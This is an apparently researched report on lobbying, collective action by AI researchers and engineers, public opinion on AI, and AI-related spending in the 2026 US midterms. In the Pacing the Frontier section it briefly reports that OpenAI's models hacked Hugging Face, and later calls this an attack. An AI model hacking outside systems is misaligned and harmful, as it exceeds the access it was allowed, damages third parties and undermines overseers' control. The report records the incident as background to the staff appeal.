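*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and three colleagues, studied organised groups more directly by following their campaigns. The researchers picked 98 issues by asking randomly chosen Washington lobbyists what they were working on, then tracked each issue for about four years. The sample included some famous disputes and many obscure ones that pollsters would not have asked about.

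Resources predicted success only weakly. The side that spent more on lobbying or gave more to election campaigns won only about half the time. Allies in government helped much more, and the side with more senior officials behind it usually won. But on about 60 per cent of the issues, policy was the same after four years as at the start.

One reason is that spending by one side prompts spending by the other. If a bank and a retailer each spend $10 million on opposite sides of a dispute over card fees, one of them will lose, and spending will seem not to matter. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that rich and poor organisations often worked together on the same side. Comparing winners and losers cannot show how a side would have done if it had spent nothing.

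In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang collected data on federal energy bills and on energy companies' lobbying during the 2007–2008 Congress. She built a model in which companies choose how much to spend while expecting others to spend for or against them. She estimated that lobbying had a real but very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law. Even so, the average return on lobbying spending was more than 130 per cent.

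An invented example shows how both can be true. A company would gain $500 million from a bill, and by spending $1 million it raises the bill's chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points. No observer would notice so small a change, but it is worth $2.3 million on average to the company, a profit of 130 per cent. Kang's own figure depends on her model's assumptions and covers one industry over two years.

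Lobbying can be an excellent investment for a company even if it rarely decides a vote. Small shifts can also add up over many bills and years, especially when only one side lobbies. A consumer with $10 at stake can't get a comparable return by lobbying.

Sugar growers won their main victory in 1981, and the tendency of existing law to stay in place has favoured them since. A researcher studying sugar lobbying today might see growers and confectioners both spend heavily while nothing changes, and conclude that neither has much influence, missing the earlier victory. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly argued that existing policies already reflect the advantages of the groups that won in the past. They also drew their 98 issues from people who had lobbyists, so the sample could not include grievances that nobody had organised around.

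The best evidence on political money comes from *Citizens United* (2010), in which the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on companies' independent election spending. The ruling forced about half of the states to drop their own bans. Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, compared these states with the others. States that lost their bans then adopted policies more favourable to companies, but only on matters that affected companies broadly. Because the court imposed the change, it is harder to argue that friendlier politics came first and the spending followed.

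### When the many win

Consumers and patients often do better than Olson's theory implies. The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull collected cases from several countries in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), including disputes over credit, shops, medicines and farming. He argued that the main difficulty in politics is legitimacy, not organisation. A group has to persuade officials that its demands serve the public. Consumers start with an advantage, because a demand for safe medicine needs much less explanation than a demand for a higher price.

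Trumbull argues that large groups tend to win through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, in which activists, regulators and part of an industry unite around a shared story. The story might be about protecting people from harm or giving more people access to something useful. A large group may therefore not need many active members, since officials and companies with their own motives will do some of its work.

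American drug regulation shows both the strength and the limits of a small, organised group. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had greatly weakened his bill. Then Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Within months Congress unanimously passed a law that made companies prove that new drugs worked before selling them. But the law left out Kefauver's proposals to weaken drug patents and lower prices, so the industry kept what it wanted on an issue that voters, frightened about safety, were not thinking about.

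Trumbull's cases show that the many can win, but he did not choose them at random, so they cannot show how often this happens. They also leave some doubt about who was responsible for the wins. If consumers win with the help of a large retailer that also wants lower prices, the retailer might have won without them.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued more generally that whether business wins depends largely on salience, or how much attention the public pays to an issue. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules affect who controls the largest companies, but few voters follow them. In all four countries, the rules ended up close to what the managers of large companies wanted, whichever party was in power.

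When an issue is quiet, politicians gain few votes by studying it, so they rely on the people who already understand it, most of whom work for the companies concerned. Journalists rely on the same people. Expert committees also make many of the real decisions, and their seats go to managers rather than voters. Companies can therefore influence policy without bribes or even much pressure.

Once the public is paying attention, a politician who takes on business can win votes, and a rival party can punish one who doesn't. Expertise then counts for less. Culpepper contrasted takeovers with executive pay, which made headlines in the 2000s. Managers had much more trouble getting their way on pay. He claimed that business loses more often in disputes that attract public attention, not that it always loses them.

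The effect of salience is hard to measure because salience does not arise at random. The public tends to notice an industry after a disaster or a scandal, when the industry's case is already weak, so business might lose those disputes even if few people were watching. Later experiments support one step in the argument, that news can change what people want from politicians. In *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Jae-Hee Jung and Taeku Lee gave people in six countries news reports about bank scandals and found that reading them increased support for stricter bank regulation. The experiments do not show that politicians then act on that support.

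Salience may also explain part of the disagreement over Gilens and Page. Pollsters mostly ask about issues people have heard of, and Culpepper would expect the public to do best on those. The 1,779 questions are therefore likely to understate the advantage of organised groups on obscure matters such as import quotas.

### How strong is each claim?

The table ranks the main claims from best to worst supported.

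| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Existing policies usually survive, which helps whoever won in the past | Well supported, by both the 98 lobbying issues and the 1,779 survey questions |
| A policy can help a small group for decades while costing the public more than the group gains | Well supported for sugar, but one programme cannot show how common this is |
| Business does better when the public is not paying attention | Fairly well supported, though mostly by case studies |
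| Political money moves policy towards those who spend it | Fairly well supported, but the effect on any one decision seems small |
| The affluent have more influence than people in the middle | Contested, because the two groups agree so often |
| Average citizens have almost no influence on policy | Unsupported, since the data behind it cannot separate their influence from that of the affluent |
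| The organised few nearly always beat the many | Contradicted by car safety, drug regulation and airline deregulation |

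## When have AI researchers and engineers succeeded in acting together?

AI researchers and engineers have won several disputes since 2018, but one of their biggest victories lasted less than seven years. The best-known campaigns are famous partly because they achieved something, and nobody has counted the ones that failed. The famous cases therefore show what staff can do, but not how often they succeed or why some campaigns succeed and others fail.

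### Military work at Google and KAIST

In 2017 Google agreed to help the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Most employees learned of this only in early 2018. Some wrote a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About 4,000 employees, fewer than one in twenty, signed it, and around a dozen resigned. In June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Days later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop weapons, or surveillance tools that broke internationally accepted norms.

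Signing carried little risk, since a company can hardly fire 4,000 people over a letter. The staff also had some leverage because Google was competing hard for people with their skills. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's view that scarce talent and a shared culture have both helped activists in AI. But Google gave up little immediate income. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although executives hoped it would lead to much more.

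The protesters got Google to leave Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

A much smaller group won a concession that same spring. In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a military AI research centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, a professor in Sydney, organised the boycott. The researchers said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He promised this almost at once, and they called off the boycott within a week.

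Each researcher could refuse to work with KAIST without anyone's permission, and most probably gave up very little. Fifty people were also few enough for one determined professor to contact. But the boycott may not have changed much. KAIST's president said the university had never intended to build autonomous weapons, and the centre stayed open.

Google's promise lasted until February 2025, when the company removed it from its public website, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* recounts. Google executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security. Executives could drop the promise whenever it became inconvenient, and because the protesters of 2018 had gone back to work after winning it, anyone who wanted to defend it had to start organising again.

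Staff organised again a year later, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to drop their limits on military use. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reports that more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to insist on the same limits as Anthropic. Separately, about 175 Google employees and nearly 50 from OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They accused the Pentagon of making each company afraid that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*.

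This is close to the divide-and-rule model of Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier. The signatories' remedy was to create common knowledge. By March nearly 1,000 current and former employees had signed, and each had to prove they had a company email address, according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*.

Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's deal, which covered classified work. The deal allows "any lawful use" and gives Google no right to veto what the government does with its AI, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. The joint letter had shown employees where other employees stood, but executives made the decisions, and neither company's executives could be sure what the other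 company would do. Refusing was also riskier than in 2018, since the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic for refusing.

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* is Alex Turner's account of trying to stop the deal as a researcher inside Google. He made his case to Dean over lunch. He also wrote a set of limits for government contracts in his own time and had experts in military and surveillance law review it, but Google never evaluated it. Senior managers insisted that the company would not give in, and then it quietly signed. Dean, the chief scientist, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but his sympathy was not enough to stop the deal. This is one side's account, though the contract itself is not in dispute.

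### When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days most of the staff had said in a signed letter that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman was back by 22 November, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the new board.

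Almost all the usual obstacles to acting together were absent. Microsoft had said it would hire anyone who left OpenAI and match their pay, so an employee who resigned would have a job even if her colleagues stayed. Senior executives also signed the letter, and everyone could see the number of signatures rising, so by the end employees may have felt it was riskier not to sign.

The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee's equity was worth $2 million with Altman in charge and $1 million without him. By helping to bring him back, she protected $1 million. If she and her colleagues instead got OpenAI to slow down by threatening to leave, and slower development reduced the value of her equity by a quarter, she would lose $500,000.

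The figures are invented, and money was not the only motive. Many employees admired Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision. But the result gives some reason to doubt that stronger staff will restrain executives, because here the staff used their strength to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee Altman.

### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to make four commitments:

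1. Not to prevent or punish criticism about risks.
2. To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism.
4. Not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signatures show how risky it felt to take part. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, and most of the others had already left their jobs. Those who had left had no labour to withhold, so their leverage came from publicity and what they knew. The famous AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, which made it harder to dismiss.

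OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline, but did not agree to the four commitments. It had dropped the ban on criticism in its exit contracts a few weeks earlier, after the press exposed it. In 2025 California passed a law that protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. The law resembles part of what the thirteen had asked for, although legislators had several other reasons to pass it. If the letter helped, the thirteen would be an example of Oliver and Marwell's critical mass.

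### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint effort by AI staff so far is a signed appeal asking the US for a way to pace AI. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The appeal had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison. They came from nearly a dozen companies (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

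*Pacing the Frontier* said that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Its signatories thought that the world might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the most advanced work.

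The signatories were in effect describing a collective action problem. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI signatory quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, thought that each company and country had an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity did not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The letter leaves open whether they are, or whether they face an assurance problem, in which case they would just need a reliable way to check on each other.

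Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. So outsiders did some of the organising that Olson thought large groups struggle to do themselves.

Both executives and ordinary staff signed the letter. The executives included Dario Amodei and several other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and, according to Notebookcheck, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter once it was public. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and Meta declined to comment.

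In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi passes on a count of signatories at three of the companies as of the evening of the launch.

| Company | Signatories | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Staff numbers from LinkedIn are rough, and some employees may not have seen the letter in time, but most people at all three companies had not signed. The share who had signed was highest at Anthropic. Its chief executive had signed, but the company also tends to attract people who worry about AI, and three companies are too few to tell whether his signature made a difference.

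### Why it was easy to sign

An employee who asks her own company to slow down is challenging the people who decide her pay. The signatories avoided this by addressing the government. A manager at Anthropic could hardly penalise someone for agreeing with the chief executive, and employees at every company could join a long list that already included senior people. In Granovetter's terms, the organisers had gathered enough signatories for people with high thresholds to join at once.

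They also asked only for tools, so people could sign whether they believed AI development must slow down now or hoped it would never have to. thezvi thinks the organisers made this easier by writing about "pacing" instead of a pause or a shutdown, and by not spelling out the worst dangers.

The signatories disagreed widely in the comments they added. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The Decoder concludes that signing the letter did not mean agreeing with the other signatories.

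This breadth made the signatures less informative. John Schulman had signed partly to create common knowledge, but the letter showed only that more than a thousand people wanted the option of slowing down. An employee who wanted to slow down immediately could not tell whether 1,200 of the signatories agreed with her or only 200. Some readers took the letter to mean more than it did. The headline of CNN's report (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*) describes Gao's position well but not Sawyer's.

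The signatories also gave up leverage by setting no deadline and not threatening to stop work or resign. They did not say what would show that it was time to slow down, or who would decide. A company could therefore endorse the letter and keep training its next model as fast as before without contradicting itself.

Executives signed the letter, so it was a poor way to put pressure on them. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, makes a broader complaint about this letter and a rival one from earlier that month, which favoured openly released models. Scott argues that the two letters point towards the same future, though they seem to contradict each other.

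The organisers' defenders reasonably reply that no company can solve a problem between companies by itself, so asking the government for help made sense as well as being safer. thezvi thought the letter was about as strong as it could be without losing signatories. The letter also let employees who had only talked in private see which colleagues were at least concerned enough to sign.

### What happened after the letter

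Altman said in a podcast interview on the day of the launch that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety went further than the letter, calling on the companies in a statement to immediately agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026).

At the end of September, the heads of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to thezvi in *AI #188*, the accord gave the companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards. This may have eased their fear that antitrust law would stop them from cooperating.

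By late November OpenAI had published figures on the perplexity of its models and suggested that other companies do the same (thezvi, *AI #196*). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. If every company published comparable figures, each could see how fast the others were moving. In early December, *AI #197* reported that OpenAI was allowing outside evaluators to work inside the company in some form, and that Amodei had published a five-part plan for AI legislation.

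These steps move in the direction the signatories wanted, but it is hard to say how many would have happened without the letter. In June, a month before the letter, Anthropic had called for an option to slow down. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed an international watchdog, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people who never read the letter. None of the steps is the government-backed international effort the signatories requested.

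### A union at Google DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff want a permanent body that can bargain for them. In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition. Only people who had already joined the union took part, not employees in general (Fortune, 2026), so the headline of Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) is misleading.

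The organisers want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the 2018 pledge, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google declined on 20 May to recognise the CWU and its partner, Unite, voluntarily, but agreed to talks through a public conciliation service. British unions can seek compulsory recognition if such talks fail, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

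The talks did not satisfy the staff, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order a ballot that the company must respect. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a CWU official who accused management of treating the talks as a "box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides. In early December, Steinhorn expected a vote soon among about 1,200 employees (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

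Winning the ballot would not give staff a say over military contracts. Google argues that they may bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays, and Semafor reports that British law limits a union's influence to things like working conditions. The organisers might be more likely to win a right to refuse particular work, since this is easier to present as a working condition than a ban on a customer would be. Even a union with narrow legal powers would have officials, funds and a list of members that the next campaign could use.

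Google dismissed American employees in 2024 for protesting against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Sofia Liguori learned about the contract from those dismissals and later joined the union effort in London. She helped organise a demonstration in February 2026, and used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal. She resigned in October after deciding that petitions were not enough. "We should have stopped working," she said in an interview quoted by HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

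DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve products such as Google's Gemini assistant. Such strikes would put direct pressure on the company, but only if enough people joined. One organiser interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) thought that militant unions take bigger risks and may win more. Most technology workers have no union. Steinhorn cites official American figures that show 3.7 per cent of people in computer and mathematical jobs belong to one, compared with about 10 per cent of workers in other jobs.

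Organising may become somewhat easier in Britain, where a new law gives unions a right of access to workplaces. The union Prospect has reached an access agreement with Google (Kelly 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The agreement covers about 7,000 employees but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Prospect can now hold meetings in Google's offices and invite people to join, but Google does not have to bargain with it.

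### Does scarce talent already hold the power?

In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade argues that the people who build the models hold more power at AI companies than chief executives do. An accomplished AI technologist once told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He accepts that the number has grown, but says that few people can push the technology further and that some of them earn $5 million or more a year. He adds that a company that loses them may not recover. As evidence that researchers and engineers can get their way, he cites Sam Altman's return to OpenAI and staff protests over military contracts.

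If he is right about the numbers, the most important researchers may be an intermediate group in Olson's sense, and each could seriously damage a company by leaving. But these researchers probably own more equity than most of their colleagues, so they would lose more from a slowdown.

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Organisers | Request | Cost of joining | Leverage | Response | What lasted |
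|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google staff | Leave the project and forswear war technology | Low for signing, high for resigning | Scarce skills, publicity | Google let the contract lapse and made a pledge | Google left Maven; the pledge lasted until 2025 |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | A professor in Sydney | No autonomous weapons without human control | Low | Academic cooperation | KAIST gave an assurance within days | The assurance; the centre stayed open |
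| OpenAI letter, 2023 | OpenAI staff, including executives | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Low, since Microsoft offered jobs | Nearly the whole workforce | The board gave way within days | Altman's return and a new board |
| Right to warn, 2024 | Current and former staff | Protection for people who raise concerns | High for current staff | Inside knowledge, publicity | OpenAI pointed to its existing hotline | Possibly some influence on later law |
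| We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff | Joint limits on military use | Low to moderate | Mostly publicity | Both companies made Pentagon deals | Contacts between staff, perhaps |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Two non-profits, with staff | Tools for slowing AI if necessary | Low | Mostly reputation | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Early work on tools, possibly for other reasons |
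| DeepMind union, 2026 | Staff and two unions | Recognition and limits on military use | Moderate | Potential strikes | Google refused voluntary recognition | Undecided in early December |

The strongest success, at OpenAI, shows that a company can hardly survive if nearly all its staff are ready to leave. But the staff wanted an executive back, had reason to expect more money if he returned, and had another company waiting to hire them, so the case does not show that they would act together over safety.

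An offer like Microsoft's makes researchers' threat to quit over their company's leader believable, because they can carry on the same work somewhere else. But researchers who quit to slow the whole industry defeat their purpose if they join a rival. They would have to leave AI development altogether for a while, or persuade staff at the other companies to stop as well. So researchers may be scarce enough to determine who runs a company but still be unable to control how fast the industry moves.

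The military disputes also count against the simplest form of the claim. Google's AI researchers were probably at least as valuable in 2026 as in 2018, yet they won in 2018 and lost in 2026. Reis had already noted signs that staff were resisting military work less than before. But a letter's failure does not prove that a strike would fail. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company worries a great deal about losing people and could not easily train replacements. Nobody has tested how executives would respond if a large share of a developer's researchers stopped work over safety or military use.

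The Brookings essay accepts much of this. It says that "Power does not deploy itself", that executives control the enormous budgets for training models, and that others will replace people who resign. It suggests that staff could press for a representative on the company's board, or for works councils, which are elected bodies that give employees a formal voice in some countries. Either would give staff a regular way to influence decisions without threatening to quit, but would not guarantee more caution. An employee representative on OpenAI's board in November 2023, for example, would very likely have voted to keep Altman.

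## How much does the public influence decisions about AI?

Researchers can refuse to build AI, but most other people have to influence it mainly through politics. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that companies are developing AI too fast and that the government should regulate it. Yet Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety by the November 2026 elections. Voters have had more success against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models.

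### What Americans say they want

In 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Of those surveyed, 72 per cent wanted to slow down AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Later polls found similar results. The figures in the table come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and from three Fox News reports: *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) and *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

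| Poll | People asked | Choices offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | American adults | AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Regulation should put protecting the public first, or promoting innovation | 80%, 19% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | AI use is moving too quickly, at the right pace or too slowly | About 60%, about 30%, 6% |
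| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, about 20% |

The AP-NORC question is one of the fairer ones because it offered a middle answer and did not mention a danger or a rival. The question about a careful approach is weaker because hardly anyone favours carelessness, although it did mention that caution might have drawbacks.

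People also want the government to act. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In May, 77 per cent of voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

The public agrees much less about what the government should do. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most of them worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. The country can slow down and stay ahead only if it has a comfortable lead or China slows down too, yet voters in the May poll split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate with other countries at all. In December they had also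 disagreed about who should oversee AI, with 28 per cent choosing the technology industry, 26 state governments, 24 Congress and 11 the president. A politician who wants to please the 80 per cent knows roughly what they want but not which law would satisfy them.

### Why a politician can ignore a large majority

Politicians have to consider both how many people hold an opinion and how many would change their vote over it. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 80,000 favour a new AI safety rule and 20,000 oppose it. If 1 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over the rule, a politician who opposes it loses 800 votes. If 5 per cent of the opponents would, perhaps because they work in the industry, a politician who supports it loses 1,000. The politician therefore loses fewer votes by opposing the rule, even though voters favour it by four to one.

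If the share of supporters who would change their vote rises to 2 per cent, opposing the rule loses her 1,600 votes and she should switch sides. The rule now matters more to how people vote, though nobody's opinion of it has changed. A campaign committee that dislikes the rule can win back some of those votes for her by paying for advertisements about crime or taxes.

AI has usually ranked low when pollsters make voters choose between issues. After the November election, *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick the five issues that mattered most to their vote. Sixty per cent picked inflation and the cost of living, and 39 per cent picked jobs and the economy. Healthcare, Social Security, corruption and immigration each got between 30 and 34 per cent. AI was not among these six issues.

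Climate change is in a similar position. Large majorities around the world tell pollsters they want their governments to do more about it. But in an October Gallup poll of 1,057 registered American voters, 29 per cent called climate change extremely important, the lowest share for any of the 11 topics, according to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*. The share was 50 per cent for both the economy and healthcare.

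By November, AI had most likely become a real consideration for many voters, but the main one for few. In an NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. These figures seem to contradict the evidence above, but voters in the NBC poll could call any number of issues a major factor, while Xu and colleagues made respondents choose five. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the NBC question covered AI and data centres together, so the poll cannot show how many people were thinking about the safety of AI models and how many about their electricity bills.

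Even voters who care strongly about AI may not know which party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 people trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Parties have little reason to take risks on an issue when voters expect little from them.

### Lobbyists in Washington and Brussels

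AI companies pay people to follow policy issues, so they can keep track of an issue even when it gets little public attention. The sums they spend on lobbying are small for companies of their size. In its disclosures to Congress, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to about $3 million over the same period. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent more than $26 million in 2025.

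The digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, up from €113 million in 2023, according to a 2025 count by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. That figure covers much more than AI. The European Union still passed its AI Act in 2024, but companies fought hard over its details.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how companies exert influence, which lobbying budgets do not show. It draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and other non-profits. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

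Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both parts are necessary, so it is not capture when a company persuades officials to adopt a good rule, or when officials write a bad law without industry influence.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
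| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| The high status of people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Campaign donations are not on this list, though they might well be if Wei and colleagues repeated the interviews now. The listed channels fit Culpepper's account of how business wins when few people are following the issue.

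Stigler expected established companies to ask for strict rules that keep out new competitors. Most of the experts feared instead that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source software and to raise the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. But most did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy.

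The study shows which kinds of influence informed outsiders noticed, but not how much any of that influence changed a law. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew. The experts named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. Preventing harm came up in all but two of the interviews, but without more agreement than that, it is hard to say when a policy goes against the public interest.

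### The money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight, and half of its money came from Anthropic. The fundraising figures in the table come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the rest from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

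| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before the final months | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

Leading the Future's record looks much better, but mostly because the network chose safe seats. It gave most of its contributions to candidates who were already expected to win, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays a report by WIRED. Backing a certain winner may earn a committee the gratitude of a member of Congress, but it doesn't change who is elected.

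Both networks concentrated on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates and fewer people vote than in general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's analysis of official filings up to late October. The analysis found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

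The most famous of these primaries was in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent almost twice as much, $15 million, to help him. Bores lost, which many people took as proof of the industry's power even though his side had spent more.

The victory also cost the network future donations. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's own employees, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The protest is another case of AI staff getting something by acting together, and it may have mattered more than most of their open letters.

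In South Carolina, two industry-linked committees spent a combined $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. The spending was not enough for her to win, but it may have narrowed the gap.

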